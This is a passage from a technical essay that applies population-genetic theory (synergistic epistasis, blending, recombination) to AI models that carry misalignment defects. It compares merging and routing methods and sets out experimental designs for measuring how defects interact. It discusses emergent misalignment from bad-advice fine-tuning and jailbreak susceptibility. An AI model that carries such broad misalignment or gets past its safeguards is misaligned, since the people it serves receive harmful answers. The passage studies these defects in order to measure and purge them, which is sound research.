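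In the earlier two-defect example, where fitness was 0.9 with one defect and 0.6 with both, the ratio falls to 0.93 after one round of selection. It stays at 1 for additive defects and rises to 1.02 for antagonistic ones.

Sohail's team applied the test to three sets of human genomes and one of Zambian fruit flies. They compared three kinds of rare variants. Synonymous variants leave the protein unchanged and should be nearly harmless, missense variants change one of its amino acids, and loss-of-function variants usually disable the gene.

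| Population | Genomes | Synonymous | Missense | Loss of function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genome of the Netherlands | 495 | 1.68 | 2.08 | 0.93 |
| US Alzheimer's study, European ancestry | 714 | 2.08 | 2.01 | 0.93 |
| Dutch controls from a motor neurone disease study | 601 | 1.75 | 1.96 | 1.00 |
| Zambian fruit flies | 191 | 57.5 | 18.5 | 0.93 |

The ratios for loss-of-function variants are below 1 in all four populations, though only just in the third, at 0.996. The team then added three more human populations and one more fly population, and compared the ratios with those of synonymous variants of matching frequency. The loss-of-function ratios were significantly lower in both species (p = 0.0003 in humans and about 0.00001 in flies). The reduction came from a shortage of individuals with many damaged genes, as expected if harmful mutations make each other worse.

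The high ratios in the other columns arise instead when a population has subgroups with different average numbers of variants. The number of variants per person then varies more than it would if variants occurred independently. Sohail and colleagues traced much of the excess in the Dutch genomes to people's geographic origin and the batch in which their DNA was sequenced. Strong selection limits this effect because it removes harmful variants before they can build up in one subgroup. When the team counted only missense variants in genes where damage is especially harmful, the ratio for the Dutch genomes fell from 2.08 to 0.94.

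The test therefore works only for variants under strong selection, and the effect is small for those variants. People in the Dutch sample carried an average of 2.6 of the loss-of-function variants counted. The hypothesis requires synergy among mild mutations, which are much more numerous, and Sohail's team leaves open whether its result extends to them.

A later study of seven mammals, *Genetic linkage disequilibrium of deleterious mutations in threatened mammals* (2024), found a similar but less consistent pattern. Loss-of-function variants occurred together less often than expected in most species, but not in tigers, sheep or golden snub-nosed monkeys, at least when the count included all but the rarest variants.

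### Can chance produce the same pattern?

Hill-Robertson interference also keeps harmful mutations apart in finite populations, even without synergy. Garcia and Lohmueller (2021), in *Negative linkage disequilibrium between amino acid changing variants reveals interference*, simulated human-like populations without epistasis. Among mutations that caused harm even when the other copy of the gene worked, those less than 10,000 letters of DNA apart still tended to lie on different copies of the chromosome.

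Garcia and Lohmueller then found the same pattern in real genomes. Among 50 Yoruba people, pairs of rare protein-changing variants lay on the same copy of a chromosome less often than pairs of synonymous variants with the same frequency and spacing (p < 0.0005). The difference was also significant in three of four other populations. In the simulations, the difference shrank as the distance between variants grew, and the human data were consistent with this, though noisy. They conclude that interference is enough to explain their data, but they did not test for synergy and do not rule it out.

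Their explanation does not apply easily to the earlier result, because interference is strongest between neighbouring sites, and most of the signal Sohail and colleagues found came from variants on different chromosomes, which recombination separates in half of all offspring. Sohail's team also simulated a population with a realistic human history and no epistasis, and chance created only a negligible association between unlinked sites.

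Even so, distance may not remove the problem completely, because simulations in *Background Selection From Unlinked Sites Causes Nonindependent Evolution of Deleterious Mutations* (2024) indicate that when harmful mutations occur very often, even those at unlinked sites stop evolving independently. The mutation rate in humans may well be that high. So the variance test gives fairly good evidence of synergy between severe mutations in humans and flies, provided that the simulations used to rule out chance are realistic enough.

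### Synergy that experiments would miss

Peck, Waxman and Welch (2012), in *Hidden Epistastic Interactions Can Favour the Evolution of Sex and Recombination*, accept that experiments have generally not found widespread synergy and that several with microbes have found antagonism. But they argue that synergy could still matter if it occurs only among genomes that have unusually few mutations and that experimenters almost never see.

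In their simplest model, the first k mutations do no harm, and every further mutation lowers log fitness by the same amount, s. An experimenter who adds mutations to individuals that already carry at least k will find no epistasis.

The flat part still affects how many mutations build up. As under truncation selection, the fittest individuals in an asexual population all end up with k mutations, the most they can carry without harm. The rest of the population descends from them and carries an average of about k + U/s. With free recombination, if nearly everyone is on the slope, the average is about U/s, regardless of k. The recombining population therefore carries k fewer mutations per individual, and its mean fitness is higher by a factor of e^(sk).

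In one of Peck and colleagues' examples, further mutations each reduce fitness by about 5%, and sexual populations are about 65% fitter than asexual ones. The formula gives this advantage when k is 10. The synergy stays hidden in the recombining population only if nearly all its members have more than 10 mutations, so they require the average to be three standard deviations above k. The variance is about equal to the average, so an average of 25, with a standard deviation of 5, just meets this condition. That corresponds to a mutation rate, U, of about 1.25.

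With these numbers, though, only a fraction e^(−25) of the asexual population would belong to its fittest class, so the population would need about 70 billion members to contain one such individual on average. In any smaller population, Muller's ratchet would soon eliminate the fittest class, and the calculation would no longer apply. Peck and colleagues acknowledge that their results for asexual reproduction require very large populations. Sex would still be advantageous in smaller populations, but the reason would be the ratchet rather than hidden synergy.

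They also note that the spread of a gene for recombination may depend on the epistasis among the genomes actually present, which experiments can detect. If so, a higher mean fitness at equilibrium does not guarantee that recombination will spread.

A straight line therefore doesn't prove that synergy is absent, but nobody has shown that real fitness curves have the shape that would hide synergy. Sohail and colleagues consider a similar curve as an explanation of how humans survive a U of 7, but argue against relying on it alone because they found synergy in real human genomes. A direct test would require creating individuals with far fewer mutations than normal and measuring their fitness, which is difficult in animals. It should be easier with AI models, because developers usually still have the base model from before any defects were added.

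### Gene networks that evolve synergy

In the studies described so far, epistasis is a fixed property of the organism. In 2006, the biologists Ricardo Azevedo and Christina Burch and their colleagues simulated populations in which epistasis could evolve. According to the University of Houston's *Sex: Why Bother?*, the results made Kondrashov's theory seem more plausible, because sexual reproduction itself could produce the synergy the theory requires.

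Klug, Park and Krug (2019), in *Recombination and mutational robustness in neutral fitness landscapes*, describe the model, in which each individual is a small network of genes, represented by a matrix of numbers for how strongly each gene affects the activity of the others. A simulation starts the network and lets the genes' activities change. The individual is viable if these activities settle into a stable pattern, and otherwise it dies. Sexual offspring inherit a mixture of their parents' matrices.

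Mixing two working networks can produce one that fails, so selection favours networks that still work after being mixed. These networks were also robust to mutations. A robust network can absorb one mutation with little effect but fails when several coincide. Recombination thus produced this pattern, called synergistic epistasis, which in turn favours recombination.

Klug and colleagues use a simpler model to show why recombination increases robustness. Suppose a genome has two sites, and an individual dies only if both are mutated. Individuals without mutations are the most robust, because either site can mutate without killing them. When parents with different single mutations recombine, some offspring inherit neither mutation and others inherit both. Those with both die, so the population moves towards the robust, mutation-free genotype.

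If each site mutates in either direction at a rate of 1 in 1,000, their equations imply that 41% of survivors have no mutations without recombination, compared with 92% when the sites recombine freely. The average survivor could tolerate 96% of possible mutations with free recombination and 71% without it. Klug's team found the same tendency in larger genomes and in several other fitness landscapes. In all of these models, recombination shuffles discrete sites, so averaging two AI models equally may not have the same effect.

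Azevedo's team had shown that recombination leads to synergy, but that synergy may still be too weak to maintain sex. In 2007, other researchers simulated similar gene networks but allowed the mode of reproduction to evolve along with epistasis. Asexual reproduction outcompeted sexual reproduction, and stronger synergy did not delay this outcome. The immediate harm from breaking up working networks seems to have outweighed the later benefit of purging harmful mutations.

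The rate of harmful mutations, U, can evolve as well, because a mutation that would damage a fragile network may be harmless in a robust one. *An Evolving Genetic Architecture Interacts with Hill–Robertson Interference* (Whitlock, Peck and colleagues, 2016) reports simulations in which interference affected how efficiently selection reduced this rate. Sex can therefore affect both of the quantities that Kondrashov's hypothesis takes as given.

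### Redundancy and the form of epistasis

The experiments above found little or no synergy in bacteria but some in flies and humans. Sanjuán and Nebot (2008) describe a broader trend in *A Network Model for the Correlation between Epistasis and Genomic Complexity*. Mutations tend to be antagonistic in viruses, roughly additive in single-celled organisms such as yeast, and synergistic in more complex organisms. To explain this, they built a model in which a mutation disables one part of a network.

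The simplest version has two separate pathways of five parts each. A pathway fails if any of its parts fails, and the network's performance is the share of pathways that still work. One mutation reduces performance to 0.5. A second mutation is equally likely to hit the failed pathway, which changes nothing, or the working one, which reduces performance to 0. Average performance after two mutations is 0.25, which is the 0.5 × 0.5 expected if the mutations don't interact, so there is no epistasis on average.

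If one pathway instead has eight parts and the other has two, both mutations hit the same pathway in 68% of cases. Average performance is then 0.34, so the mutations are antagonistic, because a pathway that has already failed can't be damaged further. This matters most in small networks, since two mutations rarely hit the same pathway when there are many pathways.

Sanjuán and Nebot then changed the network in three ways. When they let some parts serve both pathways, single mutations became more harmful and antagonism increased. When they added links through which one pathway could supply another, or duplicated some of the parts, the network could compensate for single mutations but lost this ability as mutations accumulated, which produced synergy. Extra links produced synergy readily, but duplicates had little effect on epistasis until more than half of the parts were duplicated.

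Other simulations gave partly similar results. Sanjuán and Nebot cite work with digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. Mutations in simple digital organisms are antagonistic, and removing some of an organism's tasks without shortening its genome makes their effects closer to additive. *The causes of epistasis in genetic networks* describes gene networks of different complexity that evolved to perform the same tasks. Mutations were antagonistic in small, fragile networks and synergistic in large, robust ones, which the study attributes to redundant parts rather than to size itself.

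Neither model includes the kind of neural networks used in AI, so applying their results to those networks is a prediction. Large neural networks often keep working after engineers remove many of their weights, which suggests considerable redundancy. Suppose an AI model has several partly independent tendencies that each stop it from giving harmful advice. A defect that weakens one of them might have little visible effect, but two or three defects together could leave the model with no safeguard. On this reasoning, value defects should be synergistic in large models, and more so than in small ones.

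But the same theory gives reasons to expect antagonism. Many units in a neural network take part in several functions, like the shared parts in Sanjuán and Nebot's model. And if defects from different training sets act on the same internal direction, as Nadaf's measurements suggest for three bad-advice adapters, two of them are more like two mutations in one pathway, where the second adds little. The prediction therefore depends less on a model's size than on whether its defects damage separate safeguards or the same one. One could test this by adding the same pairs of defects to small and large models from one family. If redundancy matters as the theory suggests, the models that best tolerate one defect should show the strongest synergy between two.

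## Does averaging two models recombine their defects or only dilute them?

A plain average of two models dilutes their defects without recombining them. Kondrashov's mechanism works only if offspring differ in how many defects they carry, but every equal merge of the same parents has the same half dose of each defect.

Averaging can leave selection with no variation to act on, as the two populations in the earlier example show. In the first, half of the parents carried only defect A and half carried only defect B, and recombination allowed synergistic selection to lower the average number of defects from 1 to 0.88. If every carrier of A is instead averaged with a carrier of B, all offspring have half a dose of each defect, so selection cannot lower the average. In the second population, half of the parents carried both defects and half carried neither. Averaging unlike parents again gives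 every offspring half a dose of each defect, but this time it removes variation that already existed. Selection among the unmixed parents would have lowered the average to 0.75.

### Jenkin's objection to blending

Biologists faced a similar problem in the 19th century. In June 1867 the engineer Fleeming Jenkin published an anonymous review of *On the Origin of Species*, which Darwin came to regard as the most valuable critique of the book he had read (Morris 1994). Jenkin argued that a single favourable variant could not take over a population, however large its advantage. In his racist example, quoted on a Memorial University page about the review, a white man is king of an island of Black people, but his supposed superiority never turns the islanders white. This is usually read as an argument about blending. If offspring are an average of their parents, each cross halves a rare variant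 until nothing noticeable remains. Historians disagree about how much of this argument is in Jenkin's own text.

Repeated averaging dilutes a defect in each model without reducing the total amount in the population. Each merge with an unaffected model halves the dose, so after ten successive merges it is 1/1,024 of the original. But each merge needs two parents, so in a population of constant size a model contributes to two offspring on average. After ten generations, about 1,024 models therefore carry the defect at that dose.

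Blending does remove variation. It halves the variance in every generation, according to teaching notes from the University of Utah. This happens because the average of two unrelated values has half the variance of a single value. After ten generations, less than 0.1% of the original variance is left.

This loss makes purging very slow. Suppose that models merge at random and that each new defect arrives at full strength and lowers fitness by 1%. Suppose also that harm is proportional to dose and that the effects of different defects add up. Blending halves the variance in total dose each generation and new defects add U to it, so the variance settles at about 2U. Selection lowers the average dose by roughly its strength times the variance, which is 0.01 × 2U, or 0.02U. New defects raise the average by U, so defects accumulate almost as fast as they arise. With free recombination, the variance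 builds up to U/s, where s is the 1% reduction in fitness. That is 100U, enough for selection to remove defects as fast as they arise.

Mendel's discovery that offspring inherit a gene whole or not at all answered Jenkin's objection. Gilestro adds that Jenkin's arithmetic fails even under blending if the same variant keeps arising. Similarly, many parent models may share a defect, perhaps because they trained on similar data, and averaging two parents that both have it cannot dilute it.

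### Rare behaviours in averaged outputs

Gilestro turned the objection into a proposition about models that learn from other models' outputs. He treats what a model knows as a set of items, each appearing in the model's output with some frequency. An item can be a fact, a capability or a way of behaving, so it could be a harmful habit. Each of N parents has a rare item with probability q, independently of the others, and parents that have the item produce it with frequency p. The child learns from n samples, drawn either from one parent chosen at random or from the average of all the parents' output distributions.

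If the child copies one parent, the item appears in its samples with probability

q[1 − (1 − p)ⁿ] ≈ qnp

where the approximation requires np to be far below 1. If k of the N parents have the item, its frequency in the average is kp/N, and it appears with probability of about nkp/N. Since k is qN on average, this is again qnp. Averaging makes the item more likely to be present in the mixture but proportionally less frequent there, and the two effects cancel.

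Suppose four parents each have a 50% chance of having some behaviour, and a child learns from 200 samples, drawn either from one parent or from the average of all four. If the behaviour makes up 1 in 10,000 of a carrier's outputs, it has about a 1% chance of appearing in the child's samples either way. If it makes up 1 in 100, the chance is 43% with one parent and 58% with the average. Gilestro is concerned with losing skills, so he describes averaging as safer for such common items. If the common item is a defect, averaging makes it less likely to disappear.

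The proposition applies to merging weights only by analogy. A merged model doesn't learn from a sample, so no behaviour can drop out because the sample missed it. Averaging weights also differs from averaging outputs. For example, a network might multiply its input by one weight and then by another, with fine-tuning raising both weights from 0 to 1. The fine-tuned model returns its input, while the base model returns 0. The average of their outputs is half the input, but a model with averaged weights returns ½ × ½, or a quarter of it.

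The discrepancy is smaller when the parents' weights are close together. Song and Zheng give a standard bound, by which the error of an equal average exceeds the parents' mean error by at most L/8 times the squared distance between their weights, where L measures how sharply the slope of the error can change. The dilution itself carries over from the proposition in any case, because a weight change in only one of N parents enters their average at 1/N of its strength.

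### How harm depends on the dose

Whether dilution reduces total harm depends on the dose-response curve, which gives the harm one defect does at each dose. The table shows three simple curves, with harm as a percentage of harm at full dose.

| Dose | Harm grows as the square of the dose | Harm is proportional to the dose | Harm grows as the square root of the dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
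| 1/2 | 25% | 50% | 71% |
| 1/4 | 6% | 25% | 50% |
| 1/8 | 2% | 13% | 35% |

Suppose someone replaces one faulty model and one sound model with two copies of their average. If harm grows as the square of the dose, the two copies together do half as much harm as the faulty model did alone. If harm is proportional to dose, the total is unchanged. If harm grows as the square root of the dose, the total rises to 141%.

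The curve for a real defect can be steeper than any of these. When Zhou and Rodolà averaged a misaligned model equally with a harmless one, about 1% of the broad misalignment remained. But a defect that does almost no harm at half dose also barely lowers fitness, so selection has almost no effect on it. Adding the weight changes of two half-dose models at full strength then restores the full dose, whereas averaging never raises the dose above that of the more affected parent.

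### Dominance and epistasis

The curvature of a dose-response curve corresponds to dominance in genetics. In a species with two copies of each gene, an individual can have zero, one or two bad copies. Geneticists measure dominance by h, the harm from one bad copy as a share of the harm from two. A mutation with h = 0 is completely recessive, one with h = 1 is completely dominant, and h = 0.5 means harm is proportional to the number of bad copies. If we treat half a dose as one copy, the square curve has an h of 0.25 and the square-root curve an h of 0.71.

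Epistasis, by contrast, involves two different defects. It is easy to confuse with dominance because merging two faulty models changes the dose of each defect and brings them together at the same time.

Suppose that defects A and B don't interact, and that each reduces log fitness by 1 at full dose. Under the square curve, an equal merge of a model with A and a model with B loses ¼ + ¼ = 0.5, which is less than either parent loses. Someone comparing the merge with its parents might conclude that the defects are antagonistic. Under the square-root curve, the merge loses 0.71 + 0.71 ≈ 1.41, which looks like synergy. Both results come entirely from dominance. To detect epistasis, experimenters would have to know how much harm each defect does on its own at half dose.

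Even that comparison can mislead if A and B are the same defect. Two half doses then make one full dose, and under the square curve the merge loses 1, twice the 0.5 expected from adding the two half-dose losses. The extra loss comes from the curvature within one defect, though it looks like strong synergy between two. Chasnov's description of recessivity as synergy within a gene fits this case. Nadaf found that three adapters trained on different kinds of bad advice shifted a model's activity in nearly the same direction, so this case could well occur in practice.

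The analogy with dominance fails in the next generation. An individual with one bad copy of a gene passes that copy on whole to about half of its offspring. Harmful recessive genes can therefore persist unexpressed in carriers and later reappear at full strength, and selection cannot eliminate them, as Memorial University's *Gregor Mendel 1867* notes. A merged model with half a dose of a defect has no intact copy to pass on, so averaging it with an unaffected model produces a model with a quarter of a dose.

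### Merges that produce different offspring

Developers can produce different offspring from the same parents by varying the mixing weight, but this alone does little to purge defects. The parents' shares always add up to 1, so if parent A contributes 70% of its weight change, parent B contributes 30% of its own, and a child with less of A's defect has more of B's. The balance between the two defects varies among the offspring, but their combined amount hardly changes. Only a mixing weight of 0 or 1 removes one defect entirely, and the child is then a copy of one parent.

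Inheriting separate blocks of weights comes closer to recombination than plain averaging does. *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (Abrantes, Lange and Tang, 2025) describes an evolutionary method called M2N2 that picks a random split point in the list of a model's weights and a random mixing ratio. A child might take 90% of A and 10% of B before the split point, and 10% of A and 90% of B after it. If A's defect lies entirely before the split and B's entirely after it, the child has a 0.9 dose of each defect. With the ratio reversed, it has a 0.1 dose of each. The total dose now ranges from 0.2 to 1.8, so the offspring differ in the way Kondrashov's mechanism requires.

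At a ratio of 100 to 0, each block comes entirely from one parent, as in genetic recombination. A defect confined to one block is inherited whole or not at all, while a defect whose weight changes span many layers is inherited in part. The dose-response curve determines how much harm that part does. If both defects lie in the same block, reducing one again increases the other. For image-generating models, Abrantes and colleagues merged the attention layers, which relate different parts of the input to each other, separately from the rest of the weights. They compare these groups of weights to chromosomes, each with its own split points.

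In their experiment on language models, they merged a mathematics specialist with a model trained to shop on websites, and the merged models kept part of the parents' skills. The mathematics specialist scored 74.2 on mathematics and 0 on shopping, while the shopping model scored 6.3 and 88.9. The best merged models averaged 40.2 on mathematics and 86.8 on shopping, so they kept just over half of the mathematics skill and nearly all of the shopping skill. Without split points, the mean over both tasks fell from 63.5 to 61.2. The difference is small and comes from three runs, but it suggests that blocks allow useful combinations that a single mixing ratio can't reach.

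Vose, Balma and colleagues (2019), in *Recombination of Artificial Neural Networks*, gave every new network three parents. Crossover mixed the training settings of two parents, such as the learning rate, and the third parent supplied all the weights. Vose and colleagues cite genetic theory that crossover helps a population shed harmful mutations, but in their system this could apply only to the settings. The child inherited every defect in its third parent's weights, as in asexual reproduction.

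Randomly dropping weight changes also looks like recombination at first. *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method called DARE, which sets a random share r of a model's weight changes to zero and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − r) before merging. At r = 0.9, about one in ten of the changes remains, multiplied by ten. Different runs keep different changes, so two children of the same parents have different weights.

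Their behaviour, however, should be much the same. The rescaling leaves the expected output of each layer unchanged, and random deviations largely cancel when many weights contribute. If a trait depends on m changes that contribute equally, its strength varies between children with a relative standard deviation of

√(r / ((1 − r)m))

At r = 0.9, the random variation in a defect's strength is 3% if the defect depends on 10,000 changes and 30% if it depends on 100. DARE would therefore make children differ noticeably only in defects that depend on few weights, and nobody seems to have shown that value defects do. When Yu and colleagues removed 90% of a model's changes, the similarity between its internal activity and the original's was above 0.95.

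Yu and colleagues merged an instruction-following model with a mathematics model, and the result kept both skills almost fully. They used DARE, which randomly drops some of each model's changes from the base model and rescales the rest, then added the changes together, scaled by a factor of 0.5 or 1. The merged model scored 67.5 on instructions and 66.3 on mathematics, compared with 67.2 and 64.2 for the respective specialists. They did not measure value defects but warn that gender bias and racial discrimination may persist in merged models. If developers average the changes instead of adding them, each model's changes contribute at half strength on average, as in a plain average of the two models.

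The rescaling is essential to this result. When Zhou and Rodolà kept a random half of a misaligned model's changes, apparently without rescaling them, about 1% of the broad misalignment remained, the same as at half dose. Rescaling also has limits. At a drop rate of 99%, models with 7 and 13 billion parameters failed, while one with 70 billion still worked. If fine-tuning has moved the weights far from the base model, dropping even 10% of the changes can ruin the model. One programming model's score fell from 63.4 to 0 this way. Dropping changes can therefore produce very different offspring, but mainly by destroying skills along with any defects.

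Evolutionary merging combines such operations with selection. Developers create many child models with different mixing weights, test them and keep the best. In every run of Gilestro's experiments on hard tasks, this did better than a blend fixed in advance, which failed catastrophically in one run. A child inherits all, part or none of a defect, depending on how developers merged its parents. Selection can then favour a child with less of the defect, but only if the test detects the harm.

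Repeated averaging also uses up the variation that this selection needs. When Abrantes and colleagues ran a simple genetic algorithm that merged language models and kept those with the best scores, the population lost nearly all its variety and converged on a single solution. Selection alone can have this effect, but in their experiments with small image classifiers, variety fell faster with merging than without it. M2N2 counters the loss by dividing a fixed reward for each test question among the models that answer it correctly, so a model that answers questions the others fail is especially likely to be kept. Since the reward depends only on task scores, such a model would be kept even if it had a serious value defect.

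### Routing keeps defects whole

Routing avoids dilution by keeping all the parent models separate and sending each question to the one trained for it. Gilestro compared routing with averaging on tasks where a program could grade the answers.

| Base model and tasks | Routing | Averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, hard tasks | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, hard tasks | 0.33 | 0.17 |

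On the hard tasks, routing beat averaging in every run. The larger averaged model only matched the best single specialist, and the smaller one did worse. On easy tasks, the two methods performed equally well for the 7-billion-parameter model, because its base could already do most of them and dilution could do little damage. A 0.5-billion-parameter model benefited from routing even on easy tasks. Gilestro concludes that routing's advantage depends on how far the averaged model scores below what the specialists could achieve together.

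These scores measure skills, but the same reasoning applies to defects. Routing preserves a specialist's defect at full strength for every question that specialist answers. If four specialists each have an independent 50% chance of having a given defect, the system has a 94% chance of containing it. How often the defect causes harm depends on which questions are routed to the specialists that have it. With emergent misalignment, a specialist trained on bad medical advice may also answer unrelated questions badly, so it matters which specialist handles questions outside every specialty. Developers who identify the faulty specialist can delete it, which removes all of its defects but also its skills. They can't do this after averaging the specialists into one model, because the faulty specialist is no longer a separate part.

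## How can additive, synergistic and antagonistic defects be told apart?

The basic experiment needs four models built from one base: a clean model, one with defect A, one with defect B and one with both. Experimenters use the first three to predict how harmful the fourth should be if the defects don't interact, then compare that prediction with the fourth model's actual harm. But there are several reasonable ways to make the prediction, and they can lead to different conclusions about the same four models.

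### Three scales for the same four models

Let p be the share of a model's answers that are harmful and q = 1 − p the share that are safe. The interaction between A and B can then take three forms:

- Harmful-answer rate: p_AB − p_A − p_B + p_0
- Logarithm of the safe-answer rate: ln q_AB − ln q_A − ln q_B + ln q_0
- Log-odds of a harmful answer: ln(p_AB/q_AB) − ln(p_A/q_A) − ln(p_B/q_B) + ln(p_0/q_0)

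Suppose the harmful-answer rate is 2% for the clean model, 12% with either defect alone and 30% with both.

| Scale | Predicted harmful-answer rate with both | Actual rate | Interaction | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful-answer rate | 22% | 30% | +0.08 | Synergistic |
| Logarithm of the safe-answer rate | 21% | 30% | −0.12 | Synergistic |
| Log-odds of a harmful answer | 48% | 30% | −0.75 | Antagonistic |

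On the scale of harmful-answer rates, each defect adds 10 points, so both together should give 22%, but the double carrier gives 30%. On the logarithmic scale, each defect multiplies the safe-answer rate by 0.898, taking it from 98% to 88%. Two defects should therefore give 79% safe answers, but the double carrier gives only 70%. The interaction is negative in this row because a higher safe-answer rate is better. On the log-odds scale, each defect multiplies the odds of a harmful answer by 6.7. Two defects should therefore raise the odds from 2:98 to about 48:52, which is a harmful-answer rate of about 48%, well above the actual 30%.

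Real measurements can also change sign in this way. Nadaf also compared his merge of four bad-data adapters with a single adapter trained on all four kinds of data. The jointly trained adapter raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 12.6 nats more than the merge did. But when he subtracted the log-probability of well-behaved answers from that of misaligned ones, the jointly trained adapter came out 9.2 nats below the merge. Both differences were statistically reliable. Every fine-tune had made the well-behaved answers more probable too, and the merge had done so least.

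### The right scale for purging

The harmful-answer rate is the right scale for estimating how many more users will receive a harmful answer. Purging depends on selection, which acts on a model's chance of being kept, copied or used as a parent, so the right scale for it is the logarithm of fitness (ln w). The interaction between two defects on this scale also has the same sign as the association that selection creates between them when they are initially independent.

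The next table applies four possible selection rules to the same four models.

| Rule | Fitness of clean model | With A or B | With both | Predicted for both without epistasis | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the model if ten test answers are all safe | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.09 | Synergistic |
| Copy it at a steady rate until its first harmful answer | 50 | 8.3 | 3.3 | 1.4 | Antagonistic |
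| Keep it if its harmful-answer rate is below 20% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Synergistic |
| Ignore harmful answers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | None |

Fitness in the second row is the average number of answers up to and including the first harmful one, which is 1/p. The defects are the same in every row, but selection would separate them under two of the rules, bring them together under another, and do neither under the last.

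Under the ten-answer test, the logarithm of fitness is ten times the logarithm of the safe-answer rate. Both scales therefore always give the same form of epistasis, which makes the safe-answer rate a sensible default when nobody knows the selection rule. A better method would be to run the real selection procedure many times on all four models and count how often each one passes.

### How many answers and how many training runs?

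Detecting an interaction takes many more answers than detecting a single defect, because the errors of four models add up. Suppose experimenters want to detect an interaction of size E in the harmful-answer rate with 80% power, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. The number of answers they need from each model is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × Σ p(1 − p) / E²

where the sum runs over the four models. In the example the sum is 0.441 and E is 0.08, so n is about 540. Showing that defect A alone raises the rate from 2% to 12% takes only about 100 answers per model. If the interaction were 4 points instead of 8, n would rise to about 2,100. On the other two scales, the same data would need about 385 answers per model (logarithm of the safe-answer rate) or 1,030 (log-odds).

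Zhou and Rodolà collected about 1,400 coherent answers per setting in their main dilution experiments and 480 where they expected large effects. A sample of 480 would be slightly too small to detect the 8-point interaction.

These calculations assume that answers are independent, which they aren't if a model answers the same question many times. Nadaf therefore treats the question as the unit of analysis. In the four-model experiment, all the models should answer the same questions, so experimenters can calculate the interaction for each question and see how much it varies. With only eight questions, sampling more answers to each one soon stops improving the estimate much.

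Variation between training runs is an even bigger problem. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned small models on harmless instructions, repeating each run with five random seeds. In the most extreme case, a model trained the same way fulfilled 73% of unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another. This 9-point difference is larger than the interaction in the example.

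Suppose a model's harmful-answer rate varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. The interaction combines four models, so this variation alone gives it a standard deviation of 6 points, however many answers each model gives. An experimenter who trained each model once, sampled 540 answers from each and ignored the variation between runs would find a statistically significant interaction about 40% of the time even if none existed. Reaching 80% power takes about six runs of each model with 540 answers per run, or ten runs with 100 answers each, which is less than a third as many answers in total. Both designs need slightly more runs in practice, because experimenters have to estimate the variation from few runs. If each double carrier is a merge of one particular A model and one particular B model, calculating the interaction within each such set cancels some of the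 variation.

Some traits vary more between runs than others. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that the accuracy of a fine-tuned 35-billion-parameter model varied more between seeds than between any of the training recipes tested, while its reasoning language was the same with all three seeds. Accuracy and reasoning language are not value defects, but these results suggest measuring how much a defect varies between runs before deciding how many runs to make.

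Fine-tuning one base model many times doesn't capture the variation between base models. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, gave 75 base models the same safety training with two seeds each and tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. The pretraining data accounted for 49% of the variance in how often the models failed, the individual base model for 32% and the safety-training seed for 19%, though all three estimates are rough. A general claim about value defects would therefore need several base models, each with its own set of four.

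### More than two defects

Purging depends on what happens as defects accumulate, so testing two together is hardly enough. *ΦX174 Attenuation by Whole-Genome Codon Deoptimization* (Van Leuven, Ederer and colleagues, 2020) describes a good design for testing more. The team took ΦX174, a small virus that infects *Escherichia coli*, and rewrote fragments of its genes with codons (three-letter DNA words) that the bacterium rarely uses. The proteins stayed the same, but the virus usually grew more slowly. For each gene with several fragments, the team built every combination of rewritten and original versions. Gene A had four fragments, which gives 16 combinations.

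They then measured how much each fragment reduced the virus's fitness on every background, meaning every combination of the other fragments in that gene. Without epistasis, the reduction is the same on all backgrounds. A larger reduction on backgrounds that are already unfit indicates synergy, and a larger reduction on fit backgrounds indicates antagonism. They measured fitness in doublings per hour, so it was already on a logarithmic scale.

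Of the three genes they analysed this way, the fragments of gene A were clearly antagonistic, those of gene F fitted an additive model best, and those of gene H fitted a synergistic model best. Each of the three fragments of gene H was almost harmless alone, but together they greatly slowed the virus's growth. Only gene A had enough data to reject any of the models at the 5% level. An AI experiment should therefore probably include at least four defects, in all 16 combinations.

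Measurement error can make defects look antagonistic under this method. If error makes a background look fitter than it is, the next fragment also seems to reduce fitness more. Each variant also appears in several comparisons, so the errors are related. Van Leuven and colleagues dealt with this by simulating 10,000 data sets under each model and comparing the real slopes with the simulated ones. With AI models, experimenters can also use one set of answers to measure the background's fitness and a fresh set to measure how much the added defect reduces it.

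Van Leuven's team compared three models of epistasis but did not estimate the quantities α and β in Charlesworth's fitness curve. For defects of unequal size, we can write that curve as

ln w = ln w_0 − Σ a_i x_i − β n(n − 1)/2

where x_i is 1 if defect i is present and 0 otherwise, a_i is the harm that defect i does alone, n is the number of defects present, and n(n − 1)/2 is the number of pairs among them. A negative β means antagonism. If all defects are equally harmful, each a_i equals α + β/2, which gives the earlier formula.

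If fitness in the worked example equals the safe-answer rate, α is 0.047 and β is 0.121. The curve then predicts a safe-answer rate of 49% with three defects and 31% with four, compared with 71% and 64% if the defects were additive. These gaps of 22 and 33 points are much larger than the 9-point gap with two defects, so adding defects makes the forms of epistasis easier to tell apart.

With four defects, the curve uses 6 numbers to describe 16 models. The remaining differences between the models and the curve show whether some pairs of defects interact more strongly than others. This matters because Otto and Feldman showed that synergy favours recombination only if it is fairly uniform.

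Testing every combination of ten defects would require 1,024 models, which is too many to build, so experimenters would have to build only some of them. *Inferring a complete genotype-phenotype map from a small number of measured phenotypes* suggests that this can work. It covers eight mutations that affect how well a malaria protein transports the drug chloroquine. The researchers measured only 29.7% of the combinations. They predicted the rest much better by estimating one overall curve, with a step between working and non-working proteins, than by estimating individual interactions.

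### Confounds and controls

Several features of the experiment can produce an apparent interaction between defects that combine additively.

**The judge's threshold.** Suppose that alignment scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20, and that each defect lowers the average score by 17.6 points, whatever else is present. If the clean model averages 71 points, 2% of its answers fall below the usual misalignment threshold of 30. With one defect, 12% do. Adding the two defects' effects on the harmful-answer scale gives a prediction of 22%, but the rate with both is 38%, so they look strongly synergistic. At a threshold of 60, the rate with both is 89% and the prediction is 96%, so the same defects look antagonistic.

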